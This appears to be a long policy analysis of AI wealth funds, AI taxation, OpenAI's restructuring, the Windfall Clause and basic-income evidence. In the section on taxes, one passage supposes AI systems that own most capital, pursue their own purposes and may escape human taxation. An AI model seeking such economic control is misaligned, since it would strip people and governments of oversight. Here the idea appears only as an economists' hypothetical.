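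The broader portfolio has an advantage over Sanders's. If competition makes AI cheap, most of the gains may go to the hospitals, banks and factories that use it, and a fund that owned only AI developers would miss them. But the passage Gardels quotes about the fund covers returns, not votes. Roll Call reports that Sanders wants to go further than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by giving the public the power to refuse harmful developments.

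Gardels also recalls an earlier idea of Altman's, in which companies above a certain value would give such a fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year. If the fund kept them all, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after about 27. It would take longer to reach the same stake than under Sanders's plan, which would give investors and voters time to see how the fund uses its votes.

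In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reportedly made a much smaller offer. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of 2 July that the company's executives had suggested a 5 percent stake in talks with the Trump administration. The talks were at an early stage, other AI developers might have to give up 5 percent too, and the plan might need an act of Congress. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes the offer as a donation of 1 to 5 percent. Sanders has described the companies' approach as offering "5% of our profits", according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). This understates the offer, because a share also carries a claim on future growth.

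On 5 June President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and make the public a partner in the AI revolution (Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Tom's Hardware reports that Vice President Vance said Trump favoured a public stake but preferred "pre-distribution", giving people ownership at the start instead of cash later. If citizens received the shares personally, they could sell them when they needed money. Many would probably sell early and cheaply, as Russians did with their privatisation vouchers in the 1990s, and the shares would end up with the same investors as before.

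The industry is less united than Sanders suggests. His bill lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI sovereign wealth fund, but it quotes Musk proposing only government payments to citizens. Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI, yet Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described the company as "sitting it out" when the talks became public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also mentioned taxes on AI companies and investment accounts for every citizen as possible remedies if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers.

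Neither OpenAI nor the White House has announced an agreement. Meanwhile, the government has become a much larger shareholder in other industries. On 1 December CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* counted stakes in companies from small mining firms to the chipmaker Intel, and reported that Trump had raised the idea of investing in Nvidia. The United States has no national fund to hold these shares for citizens. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan one, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that an executive order cannot create it (Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*).

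### What Britain could trade for a stake

Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, thinks the state should get shares in AI companies in return for what it contributes. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would receive part of the gains whenever public money, infrastructure or data helped to create private wealth. His best example is electricity. In July 2026 another 315 data-centre projects had applied to join the British grid, though some applications were probably speculative, and Microsoft was among the firms offered connection dates as late as 2033. A company might be willing to give up some equity to be connected in 2028 instead.

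Byrne can point to specific things that the British state provides, which is a firmer basis for a public claim than the one in Sanders's bill. The bill calls AI a "public resource" because companies trained it on humanity's books, music, code and conversations. That argument has some moral force, but much of the material came from other countries, so it does not explain why only Americans should receive the money. In a shorter article, *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall*, Byrne (2026) adds that workers contribute too, since firms depend on them to find new uses for AI.

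In another British plan, published by LabourList (2026), the MP Anna Gelderd proposes a fund that would collect royalties and equity from companies using public data. She compares Britain with Norway, which saved its oil revenue in a fund now worth more than £1.5 trillion. Lib Dem Voice's *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence* calls for a Citizens' Ownership Fund that would hold shares in AI and technology companies and pay everyone the same dividend. However, a government that borrows to buy shares at the market price gains only if they return more than the interest, a risk it avoids when it receives shares in exchange for data or a grid connection.

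Byrne wants to expand the British government's Sovereign AI Fund, which launched in April 2026 with £500 million to invest, according to 150sec. A 5 percent payout on that sum would give each of Britain's 69 million people 36 pence a year. Paying each person £100 a year at the same rate would require a fund of £138 billion, 276 times as large.

The New Statesman doubts that Britain can have this debate, because it lacks an AI industry of its own. That is a strong objection to a British version of Sanders's tax, since Parliament cannot easily make an American company issue shares to the state, but it is a weaker objection to Byrne's plan, which only requires the state to have something the company wants, such as a grid connection. The state loses its bargaining power once the company has that connection, and other countries may offer one without asking for shares. Ministers would have to agree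 the stake before granting it, and insist on shares in a business that will make a profit. Multinational companies can move profits between subsidiaries, so equity in a British data centre might be worth little more than the building. Byrne's fund remains a proposal, and the existing £500 million fund pays no dividend to citizens.

### OpenAI's charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, which has no owners and cannot pay out profits. It could not raise enough money from donations, so in 2019 it created a company whose investors could earn a limited return. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they invested, and the non-profit would get everything above that. The cap worked somewhat like the Windfall Clause, a proposed contract under which a company would give away part of any extreme profits.

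In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth around $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation would get more shares if the share price had risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Whether this was a good exchange for the charity depends on how much money OpenAI makes. Suppose, with invented figures, that investors had put in $10 billion and could receive at most 20 times that amount, or $200 billion, before the charity received anything.

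| Total profits paid out over the years | Charity's part under the cap | Charity's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $250 billion | $50 billion | $65 billion |
| $1 trillion | $800 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The charity does better with shares if OpenAI becomes only moderately successful, and it can sell some of them long before investors would have reached their cap. The cap would have been far better for the public if AI produced the enormous wealth that OpenAI expects. In this example, the exchange favours investors once total payouts pass $270 billion. The promise of further shares after 15 years reduces the public's loss, but we cannot value it without knowing how many shares the charity would get.

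The foundation has more control than its quarter of the equity alone would give it, because it appoints and can remove the company's directors. But when the restructuring took effect, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The public elects none of them, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, negotiated conditions for the restructuring and can go to court if the foundation neglects its mission.

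The charity's power was tested earlier, in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its engineers. Sanders's commission could face the same threat if it tried to stop a product that a company's staff and private investors badly wanted.

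The charity also decides who benefits. It has committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI, and it pays citizens nothing directly. If it spent 5 percent of the original $130 billion each year, it would spend $6.5 billion, or about $19 per American. That is three times what the government would pay out from a 5 percent stake in OpenAI, and the money is already set aside for charitable purposes. Citizens have no vote on how the charity spends it, though medical research could be worth far more to them than $19 each.

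### Whether the Sanders tax is legal

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without fair compensation. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, raised a related moral objection when he wrote that "asset seizure is evil" (Kasanmascheff (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Proposes $7 Trillion AI Wealth Fund Bill*). Supporters can answer that Congress has broad powers to tax and that a high tax rate does not by itself make a tax a seizure.

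That answer would be stronger if a company could pay in cash. Under the bill, a company would have to hand over the shares and their voting rights even if it offered the shares' full value in cash. A court could reasonably see this as taking control of the company and not just raising revenue.

The Constitution also requires "direct" taxes, such as those on property, to be divided among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. The bill tries to avoid this rule by calling its tax an excise on AI activity. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an excise on doing business as a corporation, but that tax took 1 percent of a company's income, while this one would take half of a company's equity. The companies would sue, and neither side could be confident of winning.

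A negotiated stake carries much less legal risk because the company agrees to it, but it will agree only if it expects something in return. Prospect suggests that Altman might see a 5 percent stake as a bargain if it protected OpenAI from strict regulation or encouraged Washington to ban its Chinese competitors.

### Companies that leave or never start

Tan also called the bill "a war on building startups". An investor might expect shares in a young AI company to be worth $100 million one day. If the company crossed the threshold, her shares would be worth $50 million instead, so she would pay about half as much for them now. Founders would still become rich, and many would stay for America's customers, engineers and computing power, but there would be a large incentive to start the next company elsewhere.

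The bill makes it hard for existing companies to escape by moving abroad. A foreign company that bought an American AI business would count as American if the business's old shareholders owned more than half of the foreign company, or if it was run mainly from the United States and had at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income there. It could avoid this only if it did substantial business in its new home country. These rules would not apply to a company that its founder incorporated in Toronto from the beginning.

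A higher threshold would remove much of this problem. Most of the $7 trillion would come from a few enormous companies, so raising it from $200 million to, say, $10 billion in sales would spare nearly every start-up and still bring in most of the money. A rate that rose gradually with sales would also remove the cliff.

### A fund that owns a single industry

Sanders's fund would invest in only one industry, which sensible investors avoid doing with their savings. If AI shares halved in value, the payout would halve too, and the government might be short of tax revenue at the same time.

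However, the fund is meant to compensate people for what AI does to their jobs. If AI replaces many workers, the companies that make it will probably be very valuable, so payments will be high when people need them most. If AI disappoints, payments will be low, but more people will have kept their wages. In this respect, the fund would work better as insurance than a broad collection of shares would.

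The insurance would fail if AI replaced workers while competition kept AI companies' profits low. OpenAI's broader fund would pay less than Sanders's if AI companies did as well as possible, but it would protect workers in more of the other cases.

### A regulator with something to lose

DeHaven's main objection is that a government cannot neutrally regulate an AI company it partly owns, because it also buys from, taxes and investigates the company, and may have to prosecute it. He adds that the funds in Norway and Alaska hold money from natural resources that their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares in private companies.

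The conflict partly exists already, since the federal government takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax and therefore gains when companies do well. If a company paid out all its remaining profits as dividends, a 5 percent stake would raise the government's total claim on profits to about 25 percent, and a 50 percent stake would raise it to about 60 percent. Suppose a safety rule would cut OpenAI's value by $100 billion. With a 5 percent stake, the public's holding would lose $5 billion, which officials could easily defend if the rule prevented a serious accident. With a 50 percent stake, it would lose $50 billion, which would be much harder to defend, especially if voters' yearly payments fell as a result.

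However, even a small stake gives the government a new reason to favour particular companies. It taxes every profitable AI firm in the country but would own shares in only some, and it could raise the value of those shares by blocking a rival.

Governments can separate a financial stake in AI companies from control over them. A fund could hold non-voting shares in companies across the economy and leave safety rules to a regulator that has no part in managing the fund. A government could also have some control without a financial stake. Deutscher recalls that the U.S. government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions. A similar share in an AI company could let the government block the release of a dangerous model, and the government would not profit from approving it. Either arrangement would serve the public better than Sanders's,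 in which the same seven people would be responsible for both AI safety and the size of everyone's payment.

### What people tell pollsters

Public ownership seems popular. Pearl (2026), in *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, reports a poll published by July 2026 in which 69 percent of Americans supported a plan like Sanders's. Support that broad must include many Republicans, which would help explain Trump's interest.

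Such answers depend heavily on what the question mentions. People are likely to say yes when asked, "Should the public own part of the largest AI companies?" Fewer might agree if they were told that their pension fund would lose half of its AI shares, that the president's party could control the votes, or that the $1,000 depended on dividends most AI companies do not pay. The figure is better evidence of support for sharing AI's wealth than of support for this bill.

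In May 2026, the Policy Institute at King's College London asked the British public who would gain from AI. According to Byrne, 65 percent expected the economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7 percent thought society would share them fairly. He uses these figures to argue for his fund, but they measure distrust of the present arrangement, and people who distrust large companies may not trust a government fund either. Byrne himself quotes the American think tank Third Way, which found that US opposition to data centres came more from anger at large corporations and government than from feelings about AI.

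## Taxes on automation and contracts that share extreme profits

A government can tax the wealth that AI produces without owning any part of an AI company. Most proposals for new taxes assume that AI moves income from workers to owners, which would leave governments that rely on wage taxes short of money just as more people needed help. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports only part of that assumption.

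### What AI has done to jobs and pay so far

American workers' share of business income fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. AI cannot explain most of the decline. A chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows the share at 66.2 percent in late 1960 and mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Barr, a Federal Reserve official, dates the start of the fall to 2001.

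The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job loss. But in occupations exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and base pay had hardly changed. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and part of it predates generative AI, so they call their results descriptive, not causal.

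Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, found almost the reverse in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared 321 occupations using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. Heavy use of AI had no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in those occupations fell by 6.7 percent after 2023, and by much more among service workers. They estimate a loss of $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Their data end in 2025 and cover workers of all ages, so they could easily miss a fall in hiring that affected only the youngest, but this does not explain why they found lower pay and the other team did not.

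Many people expected graduate unemployment to jump in the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, also found no significant rise compared with earlier summers, even after counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This can be consistent with the 19 percent gap, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a shop instead lowers employment in programming without raising unemployment.

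*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that France's central bank published in October 2026, also found that French firms were giving fewer permanent contracts to young people in occupations exposed to AI. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. AI may therefore be making it harder to start certain careers, but nobody has yet shown that it has moved a large part of national income from workers to owners.

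### How much governments depend on wages

If AI did move income on that scale, governments would lose tax revenue. Taxes linked to employment bring in roughly three quarters of US federal revenue and more than 40 percent of British tax receipts.

Suppose a country taxes wages at 40 percent and income from capital at 20 percent, and workers receive 60 of every 100 euros of income. The state collects 32 euros, 24 from wages and 8 from capital. AI then raises total income to 112 euros but cuts the workers' share to 55 percent. Tax revenue grows to 34.72 euros but falls from 32 to 31 percent of income. If spending on hospitals and schools grows as fast as the economy, the state needs 35.84 euros and is 1.12 euros short.

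Bastani, Graetz and colleagues found a similar result using a model of the 27 EU countries in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026). In their main scenario, machines take over a further 5 percent of tasks in private firms and 2.5 percent in public services. Output grows by 12 percent, but the budget deficit widens by nearly one percent of output. Deficits widen over three times as much in Slovakia and Greece as in Luxembourg and the Netherlands, mainly because the gap between taxes on work and taxes on capital varies by country.

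The result depends on how much voters demand from public services. In the main scenario, services grow by 11.3 percent because richer citizens want more of them. The government could afford 7.3 percent growth without widening the deficit, and freezing services at today's level would shrink the deficit by 1.5 percent of output. If foreigners own the new machines, the deficit grows even with frozen services, because the owners spend their income abroad and may pay tax on it there. That matters for Europe, which buys much of its AI from American companies. The model leaves out any rise in unemployment, which would add to the cost.

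### A tax code that favours software

Taxes can also affect how much firms automate. In 2020 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argued that the US tax system is biased against labour and has led firms to automate more than is efficient. They estimated that the effective tax rate was above 25 percent on labour and, after the 2017 tax cuts, about 5 percent on equipment and software.

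Suppose a clerk would process a firm's invoices for $60,000 a year, and software would do the same work for $63,000. Without taxes, the firm hires the clerk. But American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages, which adds $4,590 and brings her cost to $64,590. The firm therefore buys the software and saves $1,590, even though the software uses $3,000 more in resources. The government loses the clerk's income tax and $9,180 in payroll tax, half of which she would have paid herself. Corporate tax does not change the choice if the firm can deduct either cost in full. The clerk could keep her job by accepting about $58,500, but then she would bear the tax herself.

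Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that deductions can even turn the tax on an investment into a subsidy. Suppose a profitable company can borrow at 5 percent and spends $100,000 on equipment that will bring in $105,000 a year later. Without taxes, it would break even. If there is a 21 percent corporate tax and the company can deduct the full price immediately, it saves $21,000 in tax and has to borrow only $79,000. A year later, it pays 21 percent of the $105,000 in tax and has $82,950 left, which is what it owes the bank. But it can also deduct the $3,950 of interest, which saves another $830 and gives it a profit on the investment.

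Without the interest deduction, the project would break even after tax as well. A government that wants to stop subsidising automation could start by ending the deduction, because it would not have to decide which machines count as robots. But this would make borrowing more expensive for companies in every industry, including those that automate nothing.

### Taxes that still work when wages shrink

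Korinek and Lockwood ask which taxes a government should use if AI eventually does nearly all valuable work. They distinguish the normal return on an investment, which is just enough to make it worthwhile, from rent, which is anything above that. The $5,000 that the equipment earned was a normal return. If the same equipment brought in $300,000 because the company had no competitors, the extra $195,000 would be rent. A tax on the normal return discourages investment, but the company would still buy the equipment if the state took much of the rent.

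Raising tax rates on wages would become less effective as labour's share of output falls. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, labour tax revenue peaks at *s* / (1 + *εs*) of output, where *s* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their work when take-home pay falls. If a 10 percent pay cut makes people work about 5 percent less, *ε* is 0.5. With a labour share of 60 percent, the tax could then raise at most 46 percent of output. With a share of 30 percent, it could raise at most 26 percent, and only by taking 87 percent of wages. American governments now collect about 25 percent of output from all taxes combined.

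Korinek and Lockwood would therefore rely mainly on taxing consumption. Suppose a tax adds 25 percent to every price. Someone with $100 can buy goods worth $80 today, or save the money at 5 percent and buy goods worth $84 next year. She still gains 5 percent by waiting, so the tax does not discourage saving. If the government instead took half of her interest, she would gain only 2.5 percent. The consumption tax also applies to income from every source once people spend it, whether it came from work or from shares in an AI company.

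Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax would have to add about 37.5 percent to prices to replace all current US taxes. Such a tax takes a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones, because poor households spend nearly everything they earn. In the model, equal cash payments to everyone correct for this. A sudden switch would also hurt pensioners, who paid income tax on the money they saved and would be taxed again when they spent it.

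Owners of AI companies could let their wealth grow untaxed for decades and use it to buy other companies or influence politics. Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on the normal return to capital if consumption taxes cannot go high enough, but mainly to redistribute income. Their model does not include the influence that unspent wealth gives its owners, which is a separate reason to tax capital.

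They also consider a more distant possibility, in which AI systems own most capital and use it for their own purposes. A consumption tax would miss this wealth because no human spends it. In the simplest version of their model, the government should then take about 4 percent of the AI systems' capital each year, which is a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future.

Suppose the AI's capital is worth 100 and grows by 20 percent a year before tax. A government that took all the growth would collect 20 every year. If it instead took 4 percent of the total capital at the end of each year, it would collect 4.8 in the first year, but the capital would keep growing, and the government would collect more than 20 a year from the twelfth year on. This assumes that humans could still make such an AI pay, which seems doubtful if it controlled most of the economy.

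### Taxing robots, tokens, spending and capital

Many proposals for taxing AI target something more visible than consumption, such as machines (a robot tax) or the use of AI models (a token tax). Use is measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and produces.

| Tax | What it falls on | Ways to avoid it | Effect on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Redesign the machine so that it no longer counts, or automate with software | Discourages buying robots |
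| Token tax | Use of AI models | Use a foreign service, or run a downloaded model | Small if only consumers pay, larger if businesses do |
| Consumption tax | Everything people buy | Shop abroad, pay in cash, or do the work at home | Small |
| Capital tax | Profits, interest and dividends | Move profits to a low-tax country | Discourages investment unless it falls only on rent |

A robot tax is the hardest of the four to defend. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) notes that sceptics find such taxes difficult to define, administer and justify. If a delivery company replaced its drivers with robots and its dispatchers with software, the tax would fall only on the robots. It would also treat a machine that replaces a worker the same as one that protects a worker from back injury.

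The MIT economists Costinot and Werning estimated that the best tax on robots would be between 1 and 3.7 percent of their value. On a $100,000 robot, that is $1,000 to $3,700, too little to change many decisions. Their estimate assumes that the government cares about inequality and cannot compensate each displaced worker directly. It takes the existing US income tax as given and uses evidence on how industrial robots affected high- and low-wage Americans. AI that replaces lawyers or programmers could affect wages very differently, so these percentages are not a sound basis for taxing software.

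Economists also disagree about when such a tax would be useful. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles favour one only while displaced workers cannot move to other jobs. Thuemmel would subsidise robots at first and tax them once they become cheap and inequality widens. Costinot and Werning find that the best tax may shrink as automation spreads. In the model of *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), governments should tax AI when office workers and other "cognitive" workers start to consider manual jobs. The evidence on young graduates does not show whether that has begun.

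A token tax could work as a consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood would charge it on a person's chatbot subscription but exempt businesses, as value-added tax does. At 10 percent, someone who paid $20 a month would owe $2. A bank's use of AI would go untaxed until customers paid for its services. If the bank also had to pay the tax, it might choose a slower method that used fewer tokens, and customers could end up paying tax on a tax. The government should charge a percentage of the price rather than a fixed sum per token, because developers decide how their models divide text into tokens. But an ordinary consumption tax on AI services would have the same effect, so a separate token tax adds little.

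Capital taxes are the most direct way to claim a share of AI's profits. A government can limit such a tax to excess profit by letting companies deduct every investment immediately and ending the deduction for interest. A company that broke even on its equipment would owe nothing on balance, while a monopolist would pay a fixed share of its excess profit. The treasury would have to compensate companies whose investments failed, or the tax would discourage risky projects. Multinationals could also move their software and patents, along with the profits from them, to countries with lower taxes. Senator Sanders's tax paid in shares would only partly avoid this problem.

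In work with Joseph Stiglitz, Korinek argued that taxes on labour-replacing technology could also encourage companies to develop tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. This would help only while human work still had substantial value.

### When people and machines produce together

Taxing only the income that AI earns requires separating that income from everyone else's. Suppose a translator alone produces $100 of work a day, an AI system alone produces $40, and the two together produce $300. Output would fall by $200 without the AI and by $260 without the translator. If each were paid the amount that would be lost without it, the payments would total $460, but there is only $300 to divide.

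The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total. Each participant's share is the average of what they add on joining, taken over every possible order of joining. The translator adds $100 if she joins first and $260 if second, so her share is $180. The AI adds $40 if it joins first and $200 if second, so its share is $120. The shares now sum to $300, but they depend on what the accountant counts as a participant.

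Suppose the AI can produce nothing without a file of the firm's earlier translations, while the file is useless to the translator without the AI. If the accountant lists the file separately, the same method gives the translator $153.33 and the AI and the file $73.33 each. The translator loses $26.67 and the AI's share falls by more than a third, even though the work hasn't changed.

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tax based on calculations of this kind, which it calls factor-origin accounting. Every AI agent or robot above a certain size would have a digital "passport" that names its legal owner and records its work. A ledger would use Shapley's method, trials with a machine switched off, or statistical estimates to divide each firm's output among people, AI, robots, data and other capital. The owner would pay tax on the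 parts credited to AI and robots. The rate would rise if the machines replaced workers and fall if the firm retrained people or created new kinds of jobs.

In one example, a delivery company cuts its staff from 100 to 30 and produces $1 million of value a month. In the ledger, AI accounts for 25 percent of that value and robots for 30 percent, a total of $550,000. After deducting $50,000 of allowed costs, the company owes 12.6 percent of the remaining $500,000, or $63,000. Of this, $25,200 funds lower payroll taxes for the remaining 30 staff, or $840 each, and $37,800 goes into a public fund.

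The proposal's weak point is the percentages, which the example assumes. If the company persuaded the tax office that people contributed 40 percent of the value instead of 30, and robots correspondingly less, its tax bill would fall to $50,400. It could also attribute more of the value to data, which the proposal does not tax. In the translation example, listing the file separately would cut the taxable amount from $120 to $73.33. The tax office could check the company's invoices, but they would not show how much the AI contributed.

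Syed and colleagues acknowledge that attribution would be approximate and that firms might describe replacement as assistance or split tasks to qualify for credits. They suggest standard methods and automated audits. Their simulation results are only qualitative, so they do not show how much revenue would remain if firms used these tactics. Passports that link each agent to an owner would still be useful for liability, like the certificates proposed for AI-run companies. For raising money, a tax on total profits or final sales seems much better, because it does not require working out who produced what.

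### How much the Windfall Clause would pay

Under the Windfall Clause, a company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became extremely large. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) measures those profits before tax, as a share of world output. In its illustrative version, the company gives away none of its profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of the portion between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of the portion between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

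Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year and a company makes a profit of $3 trillion, or 2.5 percent of that output. The company gives nothing on the first $120 billion of profit and 1 percent, or $10.8 billion, on the next $1,080 billion. It gives 20 percent, or $360 billion, on the remaining $1,800 billion, for a total of $370.8 billion.

| Yearly profit | Payment | Part of profit | Per person, for 8.2 billion people |
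|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| $200 billion | $0.8 billion | 0.4% | $0.10 |
| $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | 0.9% | $1.32 |
| $3 trillion | $370.8 billion | 12.4% | $45 |

The clause therefore does little unless a single company becomes far more profitable than any in history, even if AI makes its owners enormously rich as a group. If one company earned $12 trillion, it would give away about $2.2 trillion. If 20 independent companies earned that amount between them, each would give away $4.8 billion, for a total of $96 billion.

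O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors can promise such sums without betraying their shareholders, because the windfall will probably never come and so the promise costs little when a company signs it. If directors see a one in a thousand chance of owing $370 billion in some future year, the expected cost for that year is $370 million. If the chance rises to one in twenty, the expected cost is $18.5 billion. Signing early is therefore much easier, and leading AI companies have become far more valuable since the proposal appeared in 2020.

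Some critics worry more about who would control the money than about the cost. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that the clause would mainly benefit companies' managers by giving them more effective wealth and power than ordinary corporate governance would. This could make them more eager to win a race to build powerful AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) is more hopeful. In its mathematical model of such a race, a suitable clause can make development safer and leave every company better off if developers sign before anyone has a clear lead. But the model treats each company as a single player, so it does not answer Larks's objection, which is about managers and shareholders within a company. Keeping managers out of decisions about the donations would answer it better.

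### Who could enforce the promise

The company would sign the contract with a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it for the public good. If the company refused to pay, the distributor could sue, but the intended beneficiaries generally could not unless the contract gave them that right, an option O'Keefe and colleagues consider. The distributor would therefore need its own money and directors whom the company could not replace.

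*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that even if a court finds that a developer broke its promise to share extreme profits, the law offers no satisfactory remedy. *England & Wales & Windfalls* finds that differences between English and Delaware law could make the clause harder to enforce in Britain. For example, a promise to give money away is generally not binding in English law unless the company gets something in return or makes the promise in a formal deed.

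A company could also persuade the distributor to change the terms, much as OpenAI replaced its cap on investors' returns with ordinary shares. To prevent this, a Windfall Clause could require a court or regulator to approve any change.

No large AI developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. A government could tax extreme profits without a company's consent, and it has inspectors and courts to collect the money. But O'Keefe and colleagues point out that taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. If the company with the $3 trillion profit were American, a US tax would do little for a translator in Kenya who had lost her work to its software, whereas a distributor could pay her.

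## What regular cash payments have done in Alaska and in trials

Taxes on AI companies or a Windfall Clause would raise money, but somebody would still have to decide how to distribute it. The simplest method is a basic income, a regular cash payment that does not depend on whether a person works or looks for work. Alaska has paid its residents a small one since 1982, and researchers have tested others in the United States, Germany and Kenya.

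### How Alaska sets its dividend

Alaska collects royalties from companies that extract oil and other minerals from state land. Under a constitutional amendment of 1976, at least a quarter of this income goes into the Alaska Permanent Fund. A state-owned corporation invests the money around the world in shares, bonds, property and private companies. By 2025 the fund was worth more than $80 billion. Legislators can spend the fund's earnings by an ordinary vote, but not the original deposits.

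Since 2018, state law has capped the yearly withdrawal at about 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years. If that average is $80 billion, legislators can withdraw $4 billion and divide it between public services and the dividend. Sharing a quarter of it among 625,000 residents would give each $1,600. A dividend of $1,000 would leave $375 million more for schools, roads and other services.

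Legislators used to set the dividend by a formula tied to the fund's market performance, but they abandoned it within the last decade and widely consider it unaffordable (Fortune, 2025). Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend needs a vote every year, like other spending, so the amount now depends on budget negotiations. A budget compromise in 2021 called for $1,100, less than half of the $2,350 the governor had proposed (Alaska Public Media, 2021). In April 2026 the state House passed a draft budget with a $1,500 dividend (Smith, 2026). A month later, negotiators from both chambers settled on $1,000, plus $200 of "energy relief" because a war with Iran had raised oil prices and the state's income (KSTK, 2026).

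Alaska's first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000. The 2025 dividend was also $1,000, but after inflation it bought less than a third as much. The $1,000 AI dividend projected under Senator Sanders's bill could lose value in the same way, because it too would depend on yearly votes.

### Comparing Alaska with a mix of other states

Nearly every Alaskan receives the dividend, so economists cannot compare residents who get it with similar residents who don't. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, instead compared Alaska with a "synthetic control", a mix of other states weighted to resemble Alaska before the payments began.

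Suppose 10 percent of Alaskans worked part-time before 1982, compared with 8 percent in one other state and 14 percent in another. An average that weights the first state two thirds and the second one third is also 10 percent. If that average later rises to 11 percent while Alaska's rate rises to 12.8 percent, the estimated effect of the dividend is the difference, 1.8 percentage points.

The study found that part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent, but found no effect on overall employment. Some Alaskans may have worked less because they had more money, while others may have found jobs because their neighbours spent the dividend in local shops. Jones and Marinescu consider this plausible because the effect on employment was more favourable in businesses that sell locally.

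An experiment that pays a few hundred people scattered across a country cannot detect such an effect on local business. But the Alaskan estimate comes from a single state with an unusual, oil-dependent economy, and anything else that happened only in Alaska after 1982 could distort it. The dividend is also small, around $2,000 a person in the period the study covers (Peck, 2023, *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?*), so few people could give up a job for it.

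### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

OpenResearch, a non-profit research group, tested a much larger payment. OpenAI's Sam Altman championed the idea when he ran Y Combinator. From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities in Texas and Illinois paid 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month and another 2,000 people $50 a month. The participants were between 21 and 40 and had low incomes. Their households had earned about $29,900 on average in 2019, and the $1,000 monthly payments added 40 percent to that.

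In the latest version of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), from January 2026, recipients of the larger payment were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group. They worked about 1.3 hours less a week, counting those with no job. The employment figure is somewhat uncertain, because the drop was 2.3 points in surveys alone and 6.6 in employers' records alone. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement.

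The recipients got $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group and earned about $1,800 less, or 16 cents less for every extra dollar. Their partners cut their working hours by about as much as the recipients did. The researchers estimate that the household's other income fell by $3,200, which left it with $8,200 a year more than it would otherwise have had.

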